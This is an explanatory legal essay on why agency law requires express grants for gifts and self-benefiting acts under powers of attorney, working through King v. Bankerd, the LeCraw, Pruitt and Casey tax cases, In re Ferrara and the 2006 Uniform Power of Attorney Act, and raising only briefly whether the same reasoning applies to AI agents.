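# Why private law requires express grants for particular acts

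## How an agent gets authority, and what an express-grant rule adds

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, with legal effect for the principal. If a father asks his daughter to sell his car and she signs the contract in his name, he has sold the car. Principals usually appoint agents in broad words, but for some acts broad words are not enough. An agent appointed to do "everything I could do" may have authority to pay the principal's bills and sell the principal's shares, but not to give away the principal's savings unless the principal has named gifts. An express-grant rule, as the term is used here, is a rule that an agent has authority for a certain act only if the principal named that act, however broad the rest of the appointment. Such rules appear in family property, arbitration agreements and the running of companies. A newer question is whether the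 reasons for them also apply to AI agents, meaning AI systems that run code, send messages or spend money for a user.

The daughter's authority comes from a power of attorney, a document in which a principal appoints an agent and states the agent's powers. Her father, who is in his seventies and tired of paperwork, writes that she may do everything he could do with his property. This is a general grant, which gives broad authority without naming any particular act. She pays his bills, renews his house insurance and moves his savings to a bank with a better rate, and each of these contracts binds him. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* describes an agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality rather than a substitute for the principal. The father can give his daughter new instructions at any time, and he can end her authority even if doing so breaks a contract.

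### Actual and implied authority

US judges built most of agency law case by case, and the standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Courts rely on it heavily, though it is not a statute. Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority for an act if, when doing it, the agent "reasonably believes" that the principal wants it done, and the belief fits the principal's "manifestations" to the agent. A manifestation is anything the principal says, writes or does that conveys a wish.

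The test therefore starts from the daughter's belief, not her father's private thoughts. If he silently regrets letting her handle his shares, she can still sell them unless she knows something from which she should have inferred his regret. But her belief must be reasonable and rest on something he conveyed to her; a hunch that he would be pleased is not enough. If he asks her in March to sell the shares and tells her in April that he would rather keep them, she has no authority to sell in May. New circumstances can also end her authority, without any new words from him, if they ought to make her conclude that he would no longer agree.

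Implied authority follows from this definition. Section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free teaching text, allows an agent to do what the principal's words designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense. If a mechanic is told to fix the brakes, ordering parts seems to be included in the job, but opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology does not.

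When a principal assigns one task, the agent has little to infer about which other acts are authorized. The father's general grant leaves more to infer, because his stated objective is the management of everything he owns, and a great many acts are incidental to that. The rules for interpreting his words limit what the daughter may do. If she knows what he meant, that meaning governs. Otherwise, she must read his words as a reasonable person in her position would, taking into account the context and her duty to him.

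The doctrine of apparent authority gives outsiders some separate protection. It can bind the father to an act he never authorised if the other party reasonably believed, because of something the father himself had conveyed, that his daughter had the authority. A private instruction unknown to the bank may therefore not protect him against the bank. His daughter still answers to him for breaching it, since an agent has a duty to stay within actual authority and may have to make good the principal's loss.

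### The duty of loyalty

The duty of loyalty affects how the daughter should read her authority. She must act for her father's benefit in all matters connected with the agency, not for her own or a third party's. The American Law Institute divides this into more specific duties. She may not take a commission from a stockbroker for bringing him her father's account. If she is selling her father's car for him, she may not buy it herself or also act for another buyer. If he owns a business, she may not compete with it, and she may not use his money or confidential information for her own purposes. DeMott notes that an agent who takes a bribe breaches the duty even if the principal loses nothing.

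This duty is hard to apply in its pure form within families, because the agent is often also an heir or a joint owner. A daughter who pays for a new roof on her father's house protects his home and, quite possibly, her inheritance. *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (Whitton 2007) traces a change in the wording of the duty. The previous Restatement (1958) required an agent to act "solely" for the principal's benefit. The current one replaces "solely" with "loyally", and its drafters explained that loyal service may also benefit the agent. Under the current wording, the new roof is unobjectionable if the house needs one.

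A principal can also consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. For the consent to be effective, the agent must act in good faith, disclose the material facts and deal fairly, and the consent must concern a specific act or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) contrasts this with the general consent a principal gives by appointing an agent, which binds the principal to later contracts, including some that the principal would by then prefer to avoid. Consent to disloyalty must be a willingness for the conduct itself to occur, and DeMott compares it to a person's consent to what would otherwise be an assault or another intentional wrong. So the father's general grant lets his daughter sell the car to a stranger, but she needs his specific consent to buy it herself.

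### Strict reading of powers of attorney

Judges tended to read powers of attorney narrowly long before legislatures wrote express-grant rules. *Construction of Written Powers of Attorney* (1957), a comment in the *Ohio State Law Journal*, collects examples. In the English case *Harper v. Godsell* (1870), one business partner had empowered another to do any act that ought to be done in the first partner's affairs, but the court held that this did not let him sign a deed dissolving the partnership. In *Hogg v. Snaith* (1808), an agent with power to collect a man's navy pay and whatever anyone else owed him could not negotiate the bills he received as payment.

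American courts adopted the same practice. In *King v. Bankerd* (1985), the Supreme Court of Maryland restated the rules that a power of attorney grants only the powers it clearly sets out and that courts should discount all-embracing expressions as "meaningless verbiage". In *Aiello v. Clark* (1984), Alaska's highest court likened a power to deal with property "in any and every way and manner" to the catchall phrases that an earlier court had said "add nothing". When a document mixes general and particular words, courts read the particular powers as limiting the general one.

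This could produce odd results. In 1939 Carl von Wedel, a German national living in the United States, expected war and was preparing to go home. He gave a friend power to do "any and all acts which I could do if personally present", and added that the specific powers listed after those words were not to limit the general power. According to the Ohio comment, the friend was meant to pass the property to von Wedel's wife if von Wedel could not return. The friend did so. In *Von Wedel v. McGrath* (1950), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the friend had had no authority to give the property away, relying on the rule that general words reach only as far as the business to which the authority primarily relates. Judge Goodrich protested that although the law perhaps could not call white black, "it certainly can make white look a pretty dark grey", but he agreed with the result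 because precedent supported it.

Three years earlier, a Texas appeals court had reached the opposite result in *Dockstader v. Brown*. The principal had granted "a full and universal power of attorney" without listing particular powers, and the court upheld the agent's disposal of the principal's land. The two cases suggest that a careful drafter who lists particular powers may grant less than a careless one who doesn't. Drafters responded by writing longer documents. One New York lawyer complained in the 1940s that banks had begun refusing general language and demanding words for the particular transaction, which no lawyer could fully anticipate.

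Strict reading is still a way of finding out what the principal meant. The Maryland judges repeated an 1882 holding that strict reading cannot override the "general and cardinal rule" of giving effect to the parties' intention, which a court determines from the words, the purpose and the surrounding circumstances.

### What an express-grant rule changes

An express-grant rule removes one inference from this process. Without the rule, the daughter could reason that because her father let her do everything he could do, and he could give money to her brother, she may do so too. Loyalty and strict reading already make that reasoning doubtful, and a court might reject it after looking at the circumstances. Under the rule, it fails at once because her father did not mention gifts. The rule does not affect her authority over the bills, the insurance and the savings account.

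Article 1988 of the French Civil Code, as the Ohio comment renders it, is an unusually wide express-grant rule. A power in general terms covers only acts of management, and an agent needs express authority to sell or mortgage property. German commercial law gives general grants a much wider scope but has a rule of the same type. The *Prokura*, a general commercial power, authorises all the dealings of a trading business except selling or mortgaging land, for which the owner must add special authority.

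US states have disagreed about whether an agent needs an express grant to make gifts. Some courts inferred the authority from the facts and circumstances, often in disputes over whether the gifts still counted as part of a dead person's taxable estate. Whitton reports that several legislatures then included gift-making in general grants by default, to help families reduce tax, while others required express words, to protect principals who had lost mental capacity. NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute that a national conference of lawyers drafted for the states to adopt, requires express words for gifts and for other listed acts that could use up a principal's property or change who inherits it.

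The father can still authorise gifts by adding a line that his daughter may give his property away. An express-grant rule leaves that choice with him and settles only what happens if he is silent, whereas a prohibition would remove the choice. The American Law Institute, for example, recognises some acts as non-delegable. If an agent performs one of them, the performance does not count as the principal's, however the father words his document.

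The rule also does not replace the agent's duties. Once the father has expressly authorised gifts, the daughter has authority to make them, but she must still use it as he would expect. Whitton gives the case of a principal who authorises gifts, including gifts to the agent, on the understanding that the agent will continue a custom of equal yearly presents to all the children or grandchildren. After the principal loses capacity, the agent favours his own branch of the family. He had authority to make every one of those gifts, but he misused it. In *Estate of Kurrelmeyer* (2006), the Vermont Supreme Court treated authority and duty as separate questions. It held that a power of attorney authorised the agent to create a trust and put the principal's assets into it, and sent the case back for a decision on whether she had breached her duties by doing so. A judge can often decide whether an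 agent had authority by reading the document, but deciding whether the agent was loyal may require reconstructing what a person who can no longer testify would have wanted.

### When the principal can no longer watch

That difficulty is sharpest with a durable power of attorney, which stays in force after the principal loses mental capacity. At common law the daughter's authority would have ended with her father's capacity, when he most needed help. Virginia changed this by statute, and in 1969 the Uniform Probate Code offered the other states durable powers as a cheap alternative to a court-appointed guardian. Under the 2006 model statute a power of attorney is durable unless the principal states otherwise.

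The ordinary law of agency assumes that the principal can look at the accounts, object, and dismiss the agent. A father with advanced dementia can do none of these. He also cannot consent to a transaction or approve it afterwards, so even an honest daughter who finds a deal that would be good for both of them has nobody to ask. A guardian takes direction from a court and a trustee from the terms of a trust, but the agent of an incapacitated principal is "uniquely directionless", a phrase Whitton takes from the law professor Karen Boxx. Few states routinely supervise such agents. North Carolina required them to file an inventory and yearly accounts with a court, but let the principal waive the requirement in advance. NCCUSL instead lets relatives, caregivers and certain public agencies ask a court to review what an agent has done, which helps only if one of them notices a problem.

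Some principals postpone the agent's authority until they lose capacity, which keeps the agent away from their money until then. Whitton finds this ironic because the father would then never see his daughter act as his agent while he could still correct or replace her.

How often agents abuse durable powers is uncertain. In one national survey that Whitton cites, 53 per cent of the lawyers who responded had seen fewer than five cases of abuse; in another, 62 per cent put misuse at one per cent or less of the powers they had drafted or knew about. These are lawyers' impressions, and nobody was keeping a national count when she wrote. Victims often do not report the abuse, and in the known cases they can lose a home or a lifetime's savings.

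Courts, legislatures and commentators have given four main reasons for requiring the principal to name an act. The agent may have a conflict of interest and gain personally from the act. The act may give away the principal's property or change who inherits it. The act may be hard to undo. And a principal who signs a broadly worded grant probably did not foresee that it would cover the act.

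## Giving away an absent owner's house: King v. Bankerd (1985)

In *King v. Bankerd*, a lawyer acting under a power of attorney gave his client's share of a house to the client's estranged wife. The Maryland courts made the lawyer pay damages, even though he took nothing for himself.

Howard Bankerd and his wife bought the house in Montgomery County in 1962. They owned it as tenants by the entirety, a form of joint ownership for married couples in which neither can sell without the other and the survivor becomes the sole owner. The marriage went badly, and Mrs Bankerd moved out in 1966. In 1968 her husband "left for the west", in the words of the Supreme Court of Maryland, and she moved back in. He spent the next twelve years in Nevada, Colorado and Washington State and paid nothing towards the mortgage, taxes or upkeep.

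Before leaving, Bankerd had given a power of attorney to Arthur King, a lawyer he knew socially and through business. They had no contact from 1971 until 1975, when King wrote that the local sanitary commission was planning a sewer beside the property and that an updated power would help. He assured Bankerd that he would do nothing "detrimental to your interests". Bankerd signed the new document on 30 October 1975. It appointed King to "convey, grant, bargain and/or sell" the house "on such terms as to him may seem best", and to do everything necessary concerning the property, but it did not mention gifts. According to the state's intermediate appeal court, the Court of Special Appeals, Bankerd thanked King in his reply and called him a friend first and his lawyer next.

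Bankerd then fell silent again. In September 1977 Mrs Bankerd asked King to use the power to transfer her husband's interest in the house to her. She was close to retirement and, in King's view, "saddled" with a house she could neither sell nor mortgage. King tried to find Bankerd. He sent at least two letters to Bankerd's hotel in Carson City, Nevada. One came back, and Bankerd did not answer the other. A third letter, to another Carson City address, was also returned, and King's other inquiries failed. Mrs Bankerd told him that her husband had once tried to give the house to a neighbour who would take over the mortgage payments. King concluded that Bankerd "didn't give a damn" about the house, that he had abandoned it, and that at about 69 he might well be dead. On 21 June 1978 King signed a deed transferring Bankerd's interest to Mrs Bankerd. She paid nothing for it, and King took no fee.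 She later sold the house for $62,500.

Bankerd was alive, and in April 1981 he sued King. The trial judge found no disputed facts that needed a trial and ruled in August 1982 that King had negligently breached his duty to his client. The judge awarded Bankerd $13,555.05, a little over a fifth of the sale price, and neither appeal court explained the figure. The Court of Special Appeals upheld the judgment in 1983, as did the Supreme Court of Maryland on 27 May 1985.

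### Why the court would not infer a gift

Nearly every American court that had faced the question had held that a power to sell property, even at whatever price the agent thinks proper, implies a sale for the owner's benefit and does not cover a gift. The Maryland judges had no precedent of their own on the point, so they gave their reasons.

They first reasoned that a power to give property away is "potentially hazardous to the principal's interests", so courts should not lightly infer it from a broad grant. An agent who sells a house at a poor price still brings in some money, but one who gives it away leaves the owner with neither house nor money, even if the agent meant well. The same worry extends beyond donative acts, which transfer the principal's property for nothing or for less than its value. The Court of Special Appeals quoted a Missouri decision that named borrowing in the principal's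 name as another hazardous power that an agent cannot infer.

The judges also relied on the duty of loyalty. In *Adams Express Co. v. Trego* (1872), an earlier Maryland court had held that a power to do all acts the principal could do covers only acts for the principal's benefit, "as much as if it were so expressed". Bankerd got nothing from the deed to his wife. But people often want to make gifts, and an agent who carries out that wish is serving them. The court allowed for this, since it found it hard to imagine a benefit only where the principal had neither authorised nor intended the gift. The duty of loyalty therefore cannot settle whether Bankerd had authorised a gift, because one must know what he wanted before calling the gift disloyal. The duty does give a reason to resolve doubts against the agent.

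Finally, the court adopted a remark from a New York case, *Gaughan v. Nickoloff*, that it would be "most unusual" for an owner to authorise an agent to give property away, since a person who decides to make a gift usually decides who will receive it. A seller may not care who buys a house as long as the price is good, but choosing the recipient is most of the decision to make a gift. Bankerd's permission to choose a buyer and a price did not include permission to choose the recipient of a gift.

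This is a generalisation about how owners behave, and the judges cited no evidence for it beyond the New York opinion. It seems safe enough for a man who signed a form because of a sewer. It is less persuasive when the owner has already chosen the recipient. In *Fujino v. Clark* (1947), a Japanese national had admittedly intended to give land in Hawaii to his son. His agents deeded it to the son, but a federal court held the gift unauthorised because the owner had not "expressly and clearly" conferred the power. King urged the Maryland judges to disregard the decision as "inherently suspect" because the US government had seized the land during the war, but they declined. Since the owner's choice of recipient was not in doubt in *Fujino*, the result has to rest on the hazard of gifts or on a preference for clear documents.

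Self-benefit, meaning a gain to the agent or someone the agent must support from acting for the principal, cannot explain the outcome in *King*. King received neither property nor payment, and the trial judge found him negligent. He seems to have acted out of sympathy for a woman who had maintained the house for ten years. He did put her interests ahead of his client's, which also breaches the duty of loyalty but is a different wrong from enriching oneself. If King had never met her, the gift would have been just as dangerous to the owner, and the owner just as unlikely to have delegated the power to make it. The Supreme Court of Maryland took similar guidance from a Florida case, *Johnson v. Fraccacreta* (1977), in which a daughter had put her mother's land into the joint names of the mother and the mother's husband. The Florida court held that the daughter's broad power to sell and convey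 did not authorise the gift, even though it went to the husband and not to her.

### Three routes to authority, and why King's beliefs met none

The Maryland court held that an agent has authority to make a gift if the principal expressly conferred it, if it follows by "necessary implication" from the powers the principal conferred, or if the surrounding circumstances show that the parties clearly intended it. This rule is less strict than one that always requires an express grant.

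King's best argument on the wording was that "convey" can cover a transfer with or without payment. He cited a Rhode Island decision, *Ortman v. Streeter* (1941), that said roughly this about "grant" and "convey". The Maryland judges answered that the Rhode Island court had been trying to carry out the intentions of a woman who had left a will. They read Bankerd's words strictly and held that the wording did not expressly authorise a gift. Even an express gift clause has limits. In the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Figgins v. Cochrane* (2008), a daughter whose power of attorney expressly allowed gifts deeded her dying father's home to herself and lost it.

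The court did not discuss necessary implication separately, and it had little reason to, because King could have joined in a sale, signed the deeds and dealt with the sewer without giving anything away. An agent whose principal had told him to complete a promised gift might have a stronger argument for necessary implication, though the court offered no examples.

That left the circumstances, where King had the most to say. He pointed to the years of silence, the unpaid mortgage, the story about the neighbour and Bankerd's age. The judges replied that his beliefs "completely miss the mark". The facts explained why King had made the gift, but they did not suggest that Bankerd had intended to let him make it. Even if Bankerd did not care what happened to his house, that would not mean he had asked anyone to give it to his wife. Actual authority also requires the agent's belief to rest on something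 the principal conveyed to him, and King was relying on silence and on what Mrs Bankerd had told him.

King's individual points were not strong either. Bankerd had gone four years without contact before and then answered a letter, which the Court of Special Appeals took as a sign that silence was normal for him. The same court rejected the claim that he had abandoned the house, since abandonment requires an affirmative act, not just long non-use. Bankerd had made his offer to the neighbour, not to his wife, and on a condition that would have relieved him of the mortgage. If Bankerd had been dead, King's authority would have ended at common law, and Mrs Bankerd would have become the sole owner without any deed.

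The only direct evidence of Bankerd's intentions suggested that he did not mean to authorize a gift of the house. When he returned the 1975 document, he wrote that if he outlived his wife, and he was "ornery enough" to do so, King would have a job on his hands with the property. As the survivor he would have owned all of it, so he evidently expected to keep his interest. The judges added that King would hardly have promised to do nothing detrimental if he had thought he was getting the power to give the house away.

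### Tax-saving gifts

The main opposition to the rule came from wealthy families who used gifts to reduce estate tax. The United States taxes large estates at death, but it lets people give each recipient a limited sum every year free of gift tax; in the late 1980s the limit was $10,000. A wealthy parent with many relatives can pass on a good deal this way. If the parent then develops dementia, the rule stops the yearly gifts unless the power of attorney expressly allows them, and the family pays more tax.

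The tax code made this a steady source of litigation. Under section 2038, a person's taxable estate includes property they gave away but could still have taken back at death. If an agent had no authority to make a gift, the principal could have revoked it. So, often when nobody in the family had any complaint, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) argued that the agents had lacked authority, and the relatives who had received the money argued that the agents had been authorized.

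The relatives won in the Supreme Court of Georgia's *LeCraw v. LeCraw* (1991). Julia LeCraw had given her three sons a general power of attorney. The sons gave away $650,000 of her money in about a week around New Year 1986, in cheques of $10,000, to some forty relatives and friends, including themselves. She died that April, leaving more than $1 million. The majority read the general power as covering the gifts because they continued her practice of giving to people close to her, left her enough to live as she was used to, and reduced estate tax, as she had wanted. An assistant had also told her of the gifts while preparing the cheques, and she did not object and accepted thanks from several recipients.

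Three justices dissented. Justice Fletcher noted that the sons had paid themselves and that their mother's record of giving was weak support for gifts on this scale. The family had produced 252 of her cheques from more than six years, totalling about $30,000, and 235 were for $100 or less. Fletcher also argued that an agent who may not sell the principal's property without express consent surely may not give it away without that consent. The size of the gifts is a fair objection to the majority's reliance on past practice. But Mrs LeCraw's acceptance of the thanks is better evidence than the old cheques, because she was mentally competent and reviewed her affairs every day. The case is therefore a poor guide to what an agent may infer when the principal can no longer object.

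In the U.S. Tax Court case *Estate of Pruitt v. Commissioner* (2000), Suzanne Pruitt of Oregon could not object when her daughter gave away shares in her property. Pruitt had made gifts every year from 1980 to 1992, at first $1,000 to each of her three daughters, and later gifts to their husbands and her grandchildren as well. In 1987 she wrote to her children that money left in a will would mostly go to "old Uncle Sam, who is always hungry". When she signed her powers of attorney, her lawyer told her that they would let her daughter do anything Pruitt could do herself, and he remembered discussing gifts specifically. After Pruitt developed Alzheimer's disease, the daughter deeded shares in three Portland properties to the three daughters and their husbands, some in December 1993 and the rest in January 1994. Pruitt died that February with more than $1.4 million left.

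The court upheld the gifts but said that it would infer a power to make them only with "great caution". It relied on six conditions. Oregon had no rule against implying a power to make gifts, and its law looked to the principal's intention. Mrs Pruitt had a substantial history of giving, and her daughter's gifts were consistent with it. The gifts did not deplete Mrs Pruitt's property to her detriment, and there was clearly no fraud or abuse.

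The Maryland court's reasoning is much weaker under conditions like these. A gift that leaves the owner with $1.4 million puts her at little risk, and a woman who has given to the same family for thirteen years has already chosen the recipients. Nothing similar was true of Bankerd. The judges were wary when an agent benefited from a gift, but that did not decide these cases. The agents who won in Georgia and Oregon had each received a share of the gifts, while King had received nothing and lost.

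### Refusing a gift that the principal would have approved

Eight months after the Georgia decision, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a much stricter view in *Estate of Casey v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1991). Olive Casey, a Virginian, had given her son Robert a durable power of attorney in 1973. She later developed Alzheimer's disease. In 1982 and 1983, after her husband's death, Robert gave cash and land from her property to her three sons and to trusts for her grandchildren. The U.S. Tax Court's *Estate of Casey v. Commissioner* records disputed gifts of $146,360 and a tax demand of $56,532.51. The Tax Court judge had inferred Robert's authority to make the gifts from his mother's pattern of giving, and the Fourth Circuit reversed him.

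They first looked at the document, which authorised Robert to sell, lease and mortgage her property but did not mention gifts. They called this a "glaring omission". The document also required his transfers to be for "such consideration as he may deem advantageous". The closing words, which let him do everything she could do herself, covered only the incidental steps needed to use the listed powers. Her earlier gifts did not change this, because almost all of the couple's property had belonged to her husband, and her part in his gifts had been to sign away her dower, a wife's legal interest in her husband's land. She did this while he was alive and supporting her, so it was weak evidence of what she would want done with her own savings as a widow.

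The family also made the best argument against the rule. They said that Olive would undoubtedly have approved of the gifts, that her son had acted honourably, that she had plenty left, and that the gifts were in her best interests. The Fourth Circuit was prepared to assume all of this, but held that it had almost no bearing on what she had intended when she signed the document in 1973. A guardian might ask a court to approve such gifts as in her best interests, but an agent could not infer the power to make them from a document that did not mention them. On this reasoning, even a gift that is good for the principal needs words that allow it, whether or not the agent is loyal.

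The judges thought Virginia's courts might well adopt a flat rule for formal, durable powers. South Carolina had done so in *Fender v. Fender* (1985), which barred an agent from making gifts to anyone unless the document clearly showed that the principal meant to allow them. A flat rule would reduce the temptation to misuse a general grant, and a principal who wanted to allow gifts could easily say so in the document. The rule would matter most after the principal lost capacity, when the document's wording was often the only protection left.

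Judge Kiser agreed with that prediction but not with his colleagues' reading of Olive's intentions. He wrote that her intent was a question of fact and that he could not say the Tax Court had been clearly wrong about it. His disagreement is an argument for a flat rule, because both courts had worked from the same agreed facts and reached opposite conclusions about what a dead woman had meant eighteen years earlier.

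### Legislatures respond

Virginia's legislature rejected that approach less than five months later. The Fourth Circuit's *Estate of Joseph E. Ridenour, Deceased, James R. Ridenour v. Commissioner* (1994) describes the new statute, which allowed an agent with general authority to make gifts "in accordance with the principal's personal history of making or joining in" lifetime gifts. The words "or joining in" describe what Olive Casey had done when she signed her husband's deeds. Joseph Ridenour's son had written nine cheques of $9,500 to family members in March 1987, a week after his father became unable to communicate and less than three weeks before he died. The court applied the statute retroactively and upheld the gifts.

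Whitton records that Alabama and Tennessee also had statutes implying a power to make gifts. The Mississippi Legislature's *Senate Bill 3004* (1999) added one based on the principal's history of giving. California, Kansas, Missouri and several other states instead required express words.

McLeod (2000), in *What are the Limitations to an Attorney-in-fact's Power to Gift*, pointed out that the principal gets no real benefit from gifts that lower estate tax, because the tax falls due after death and the heirs keep the saving. If the principal had never planned in this way, nobody could be certain that he would have agreed to it. Minnesota's statutory gift power nevertheless let an agent treat saving tax as in the principal's best interest. McLeod is right about who gets the money, but some people care what their heirs receive, as Mrs Pruitt's letter shows. It is hard to know which principals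 do, and the Virginia and Mississippi legislatures chose a history of giving as the evidence.

Georgia has since moved away from the approach in *LeCraw*. Its current statutory form, *GA statutory POA* (2026), follows the 2006 uniform act and withholds authority to make gifts unless the principal has initialled that power.

Maryland considered a statute like Virginia's. The preamble to the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1122* (1996) cited *King v. Bankerd* and noted that the IRS supported the decision. Under the bill, an agent with a general grant could have made gifts that matched the principal's history of giving. Unless the power of attorney provided otherwise, gifts to the agent could not exceed the annual tax-free amount, or twice that amount if the principal was married. An agent could also have asked a court to approve other gifts, which would have weighed the principal's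 likely needs, estate plan and past giving. The bill did not pass. The Maryland General Assembly recorded an unfavourable report from the House Judiciary Committee on 26 February 1996, eighteen days after the bill's introduction, and no Senate action.

The bill would have done little for an agent in King's position. Bankerd had no known history of gifts for King to follow. The bill also required an agent to give the principal reasonable notice before going to court, and King had been unable to find Bankerd.

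## An agent who gave himself the estate: In re Ferrara (2006)

Unlike Howard Bankerd's power of attorney, which did not mention gifts, the one in *Matter of Ferrara* (2006), also cited as *In re Ferrara*, expressly allowed the agent to make unlimited gifts to himself. Bankerd's agent took nothing for himself, but this one took about $820,000 in three weeks. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that he still had to show that the gifts served the principal's best interest.

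George Ferrara was a retired stockbroker in Florida, single and without children. In June 1999 he made a will that left nothing to any relative and gave his estate to the Salvation Army, for a permanent fund in his name to support its work around Daytona Beach. He confirmed the will in August, and in December he went into hospital. His brother John and John's son Dominick came to help. According to Dominick, George wanted to move to New York to be near his family and asked him to get some powers of attorney. Dominick bought forms at a stationery shop and filled them in. George also took him to a bank and gave him a bag of IBM share certificates and certificates of deposit.

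On 15 January 2000 the two men flew to New York, where George, malnourished and weak, went straight into an assisted living facility. Ten days later he signed New York's statutory short form, a standard power of attorney, appointing John and Dominick and letting either act alone. The printed form included a limited power to make gifts of up to $10,000 each per year to a spouse, descendants and parents, so it did not cover a brother or a nephew. But Dominick had consulted a lawyer about his uncle's wishes, and the lawyer supplied a version with an extra typed clause. The clause, which George initialled, let the agents "make gifts without limitation in amount to John Ferrara and/or Dominick Ferrara".

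Nobody gave George independent legal advice. The notary was a lawyer whom Dominick and his wife knew, but she came only to notarise. She saw George read the form, and Dominick explained it to him. She did not remember anyone using the word "gift". George entered hospital four days later and died on 12 February. By then Dominick had transferred to himself the IBM shares and about $300,000 in cash from deposits, bank accounts and the sale of the Florida home. He later testified that he still owned the shares but did not recall what had happened to any of the cash. The Salvation Army learned of the will only because a Florida doctor, chasing an unpaid bill, contacted the lawyer who had drafted it.

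### Two courts accept the clause

The charity sued for the property in the Rockland County Surrogate's Court, which handles dead people's estates. In *Matter of Salvation Army v Ferrara* (2004), Judge Weiner found that George had been mentally competent and had signed the document properly. New York courts had previously presumed that an agent's gift to himself was improper unless the agent had clear and convincing proof that the principal intended it. Weiner thought that amendments in force since 1997 had ended this presumption where the document expressly allowed such gifts. The charity therefore had to prove the gifts invalid, and he held that it had failed to do so.

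The burden of proof mattered a great deal because George was dead and the main witness to his wishes was Dominick, who had his money. Dominick testified that his uncle had repeatedly said he wanted Dominick to have all his assets, to do with as he pleased. George had left no note of this, and the only other person who had heard him say it was Dominick's wife, who had heard it once. A charity would probably struggle to disprove private conversations like these.

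Weiner noticed that the statute required an agent using the printed $10,000 power to act in the principal's best interest, but he could find no such limit on larger gifts under an added clause. He suggested that the legislature enact one. An intermediate appeal court upheld his decision in 2005.

### Best interest as a second test

The New York Court of Appeals unanimously reversed because it found that the statute already required gifts to be in the principal's best interest. A principal could supplement a power on the form by raising the permitted amount or adding recipients, but the requirement still applied. Judge Read wrote that the legislature had allowed additions so that people could customise the form, "not as an escape hatch from the statute's protections". If additions had removed that requirement, an agent would have had to consider the principal's interests when giving away $10,000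 but not when giving away everything.

The court read "best interest" to cover gifts that carry out the principal's financial, estate or tax plans, even though any gift leaves the principal with less. The $10,000 limit matched the yearly tax-free amount at the time. Dominick did not claim to be carrying out any such plan. He relied on his uncle's generosity, and the court held that best interest does not include "such unqualified generosity" to an agent, especially when the gifts nearly impoverish the principal and contradict a recent will. It sent the case back to the Surrogate's Court.

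A competent adult is free to give everything to a nephew for any reason or none, so the decision frustrated George's wishes if he really said what Dominick reported. But George was competent on 25 January and could have signed the shares over himself or made a new will that day. The court said that the legislature had certainly not meant the gift power to "supplant a will". Requiring some evidence of a plan puts little burden on an honest nephew if his uncle can still act for himself. The burden is greater if the uncle falls ill before he does so, and George had only a few days before he went into hospital.

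NCCUSL's 2006 model statute gives more weight to what the principal wanted. It requires an agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations if he actually knows them, and to act in the principal's best interest only if he does not. For gifts, too, the principal's known objectives come first. If the agent does not know them, he must consider the principal's property and future needs, taxes, eligibility for public benefits, and past giving. A judge who believed Dominick might therefore have upheld his gifts under the model statute. The drafters saw that this could lead to disputes and advise principals with unusual wishes to write them down in case someone later challenges the agent.

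New York's statute has since moved in this direction. Calareso, in *Problems/Benefits of the New Power of Attorney Statute*, explains that an agent must now follow the principal's instructions or, if there are none, act in the principal's best interest. She still reads *Ferrara* to mean that an agent cannot justify a gift merely by saying that the principal wanted it.

### Authority to act and use of that authority

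Arthur King lost because he had no authority to make a gift. The typed clause left little doubt that Dominick did have authority to make gifts to himself. But George's initialling the clause did not lessen Dominick's conflict of interest, because Dominick was still deciding how much of his uncle's money to take for himself.

In *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, Whitton (2013) treats authority and its use as separate questions, as the Vermont court did in *Kurrelmeyer*. In her earlier article, she observes that financial abuse by agents is hard to detect because the transaction usually falls within the agent's actual authority. The abuse lies in the transaction's undisclosed purpose, or in a use of the property that the principal did not expect. A bank clerk who checked Dominick's document would have found a clause that plainly covered the transfer.

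Agency law limits how far George's initials can count as consent to the conflict. Whitton quotes DeMott's summary that "open-ended advance consents to disloyal conduct are not effective". The clause had no limit in amount, and the person who stood to gain explained it to George when he was sick, so it looks a lot like an open-ended consent. The New York judges decided the case on the statute without needing this argument, but it supports their result.

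Banning every act that benefits the agent would often hurt the principal, though it would be a simpler rule. Whitton imagines a father and son who own a rental property together. The son, acting as his father's agent, sells it for more than its market value because his father needs money for medical bills. The son also gains from the sale, but the model statute protects him because he acted carefully and in his father's best interest. It would not protect him if he sold the property cheaply to pay his own debts. Under the stricter common-law rule, he could be liable even for the sale that helped his father, unless his father had consented while still able to.

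The son does not need an express grant for either sale, because general authority over the father's affairs includes selling real estate. He has an obvious conflict of interest, but the model statute deals with it only through the duties that govern how he uses his authority. Evidently, a conflict of interest alone is not enough to require an express grant.

Property can also reach an agent's family without a gift. New York Appellate Digest's *The Transfer of Real Property to Decedent's Children Was a Valid Exercise* (2023) reports *Matter of Maika*, in which the Court of Appeals upheld the transfer of a parent's real estate to the parent's children. The power of attorney did not authorise gifts, but the majority held that the transfer was compensation for the children's care of the parent. According to a footnote in the opinion published by New York Courts, the question of the parent's best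 interest had not been properly preserved for appeal and was not germane in any case. Judge Troutman dissented, citing *Ferrara*, because she thought there was a factual dispute over whether the transfer was a gift.

Paying a relative fairly for years of care is not troubling self-dealing, and NCCUSL lets agents take reasonable compensation unless the principal objects. But calling a transfer a payment avoids the express-grant rule for gifts, and on the majority's approach it also avoided the question on which Dominick lost. The outcome then depends largely on how closely a court examines what the care was worth and whether the parent had agreed to pay for it.

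### Section 201(b) and the exemption for relatives

NCCUSL approved its model statute about two weeks after the decision in *Ferrara*. Section 201(b) adds a second express-grant rule, on self-benefit. Suppose a principal appoints a neighbour and authorises her to make gifts. She may give money to the principal's niece, but not to herself or to a child she is legally required to support, unless the document also allows that. The rule also covers other ways of benefiting herself or the child, such as making herself a joint owner who will inherit an account, naming herself as a beneficiary, or refusing an inheritance on the principal's behalf so that it passes to her.

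The rule does not apply to the principal's ancestors, spouse or descendants. A daughter still needs an ordinary gift power, but the document need not expressly allow her to make gifts to herself. Unless it sets a different limit, she may give each recipient, including herself, no more than the annual tax-free amount. She also has the same duties as any other agent.

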